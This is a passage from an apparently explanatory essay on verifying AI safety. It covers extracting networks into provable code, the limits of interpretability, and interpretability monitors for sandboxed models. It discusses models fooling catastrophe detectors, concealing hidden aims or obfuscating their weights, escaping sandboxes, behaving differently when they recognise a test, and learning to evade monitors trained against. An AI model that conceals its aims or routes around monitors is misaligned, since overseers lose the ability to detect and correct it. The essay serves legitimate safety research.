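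Even complete success would give the overseers only an estimate of how often a catastrophe detector would go off. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it. An extremely low estimate might then mean either that the model is harmless or that the detector cannot recognise the harm.

### Running the explanation in place of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro want to avoid having to trust a network at all. They propose using networks to discover algorithms, having AI rewrite the algorithms as ordinary code with a proof, and running only the code. Networks are good at learning because small changes to their weights produce small changes in their errors, so training can improve them step by step. A search through Python programs can't be guided this way. But this advantage matters only during learning, so they expect little or no loss of performance from replacing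 the trained network with code.

The smallest network that ARC's researchers analysed shows how this can work. It has ten weights, reads two numbers, x and then y, and should give the position of the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries, when the numbers are almost equal, because training left a tiny mismatch between quantities that ought to be the same. From their analysis, the researchers could build a version in which every weight is 1 or −1. It works like this:

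```
p = relu(x)
q = relu(-x)
r = relu(y - p + q)
s = relu(x - y)          (from p - q - y)
score for first position  = r - s
score for second position = s - r
```

For every x, p − q equals x. So r is relu(y − x), and r − s is y − x. The first position therefore wins exactly when x is smaller than y. Apart from ties, the new version is never wrong, and the proof takes three lines. Nobody had to prove anything about the trained network, which can now be discarded.

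Automatic extraction has also worked on small networks. Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, built a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks, most of which a competent programmer could have coded directly.

ARC's larger examples are less encouraging. For lists of ten, its researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design, so they had found a good way to do the task without extracting what the trained network had learned.

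Where a complete specification exists, this difference doesn't matter. A proved sorting program can replace a network that sorts, even if it works in a completely different way. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives the example of an expert who invents a way of flying a rocket to the space station. People would ask the expert for code they could verify, rather than have the expert steer the rocket. That is sensible for docking, which engineers can specify quite well, but there is no specification for good medical advice. Code extracted from a network that gives medical advice would have to preserve what makes the advice good and leave out any tendency to mislead. To separate the two, people would still need an explanation of how the network works, which extracting the code was meant to make unnecessary.

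Tegmark conjectures that this will get easier, because the share of a network's knowledge that it can express as code grows with its intelligence. Tegmark observes that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. The comparison is suggestive, but it has only two data points. People also struggle to write down some of their most reliable skills, such as recognising faces, and programmers turned to neural networks for those skills.

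The conjecture could also be true without helping much, because a larger network could express a greater share of what it has learned and still leave more unexpressed. If a small network has learned 1,000 abilities and can express 10% of them, 900 exist only in its weights, compared with 500,000 for a large network that has learned a million and can express half. A company that wanted the unexpressed abilities would still have to run the network.

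Tegmark and Omohundro write that the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify easily, which is why they want to replace the models. The same messiness makes it difficult to extract what a model has learned. They also worry that a model may be able to turn its own knowledge into code only once it is about as capable as a person, which some researchers think would be too late. Alternatively, they suggest having a second AI study the first one's weights.

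The Alignment Research Center expects a full explanation of a large network to involve structures too complex for people to understand, and it allows for explanations as large as the network itself. A proof checker could handle a program of that size, as Lean handled the Riemann proof, but people would still have to specify what the program should do.

### How far frontier models are from a guarantee

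Interpretability researchers can already learn a good deal about large models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers, including how it planned rhymes. The paper reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

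A guarantee would need to cover the whole model on every input, but much of the field, as Gross told Filan, explains one small part of a model on one small part of its data. For a claim that the model will not try to escape, the unexplained parts matter most, because the relevant mechanism may be inactive on every prompt anyone has studied. Even a well-understood part can mislead. In an image network, researchers may see that a neuron that detects curves strongly excites another. To prove anything about the second neuron, they would also have to show that no third neuron cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume there isn't one unless they find it, so most published explanations are already heuristic arguments.

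More capable models have not become easier to explain. *Returning to ARC* describes a simple test in which someone generates random maths problems and tries to predict, by analysing the model's mechanism, how many GPT-5.6 will solve. Nobody can do this, so the only way to find out is to run the model and count.

An explanation must also be faithful, meaning that the network works the way the explanation describes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes one of the standard tests. Suppose researchers think a network calculates a + b + c by first working out a + b. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copy the activity that supposedly represents 4 + 5 from the second run into the first. If they are right, the first run should output 9 + 3 = 12. This is much better evidence than a plausible story because it tests whether that activity affects the answer. But the test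 covers only the inputs researchers tried. It also assumes that different quantities occupy separate parts of the network's activity, which may be false in real models.

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by removing the parts it leaves out, or replacing them with something typical, and checking whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues point out that a proof replaces those parts with the worst possible values. An explanation can therefore pass the usual test easily and still support no useful theorem, as they found with the noise in their own networks.

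According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Without one, the claim that a model has been explained cannot serve as a step in a proof.

### A model with something to hide

Both problems get worse if the model has a reason to hide what it is doing. Cryptographers think any program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that if somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such weights, but a guarantee that holds "however intelligent the system" must also cover a system that can influence its own training or write its successor's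 weights.

ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can disguise it. This plan is reasonable but still mostly undeveloped. According to the same overview, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The overview also describes a method ARC hopes to find for telling whether a model is producing a good answer for the wrong reasons, but says that nobody at ARC seems able to spell out how it would work.

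Most evidence that existing tools can find hidden aims comes from tests in which researchers train a model to have a particular flaw or preference, then see whether others can discover it. In one case, a model had learned to love cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and examining its internal activity revealed the word "cat". Such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, so success on these models is weaker evidence that the tools would find an aim that developed gradually during ordinary training, and weaker still if the model had learned to conceal it.

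### What partial understanding adds to a box

Even a partial explanation of the model could make a sandbox safer. Guillotine, for example, still needs a way to detect misbehaviour, and an interpretability tool could do part of that job by watching for internal patterns that have accompanied deception or attempted break-ins in the past. The sandbox would then have a warning system that doesn't depend on the model's text output.

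If a model that would certainly exploit any hole has a 2% chance of escaping, a monitor that stopped nine out of ten attempts would reduce the risk to 0.2%. That success rate would come from attempts that people had staged or caught, and it could be far too optimistic for a model that knew about the monitor. Still, the monitor would probably not share the flaws of a verified kernel.

Interpretability can also make tests more informative. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of their scenarios. This partly addresses the problem with statistical certificates, because it gives overseers some idea of how a model might act when it thinks nobody is checking. The method works only for patterns that researchers have found.

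Developers will be tempted to use such a monitor in training too, penalising the model whenever it triggers an alarm. *Returning to ARC* warns that penalties for bad behaviour may teach a model to avoid being penalised rather than to behave. With an internal monitor, the model could learn to pursue the same aim through patterns the monitor doesn't recognise. ARC wants explanations strong enough to train against, but nobody has them for a frontier model, so overseers would do better to keep at least one monitor out of training. They can close the gate and investigate if that monitor raises an alarm, but the absence of an alarm means only that the model shows none of the patterns they know how to look for.
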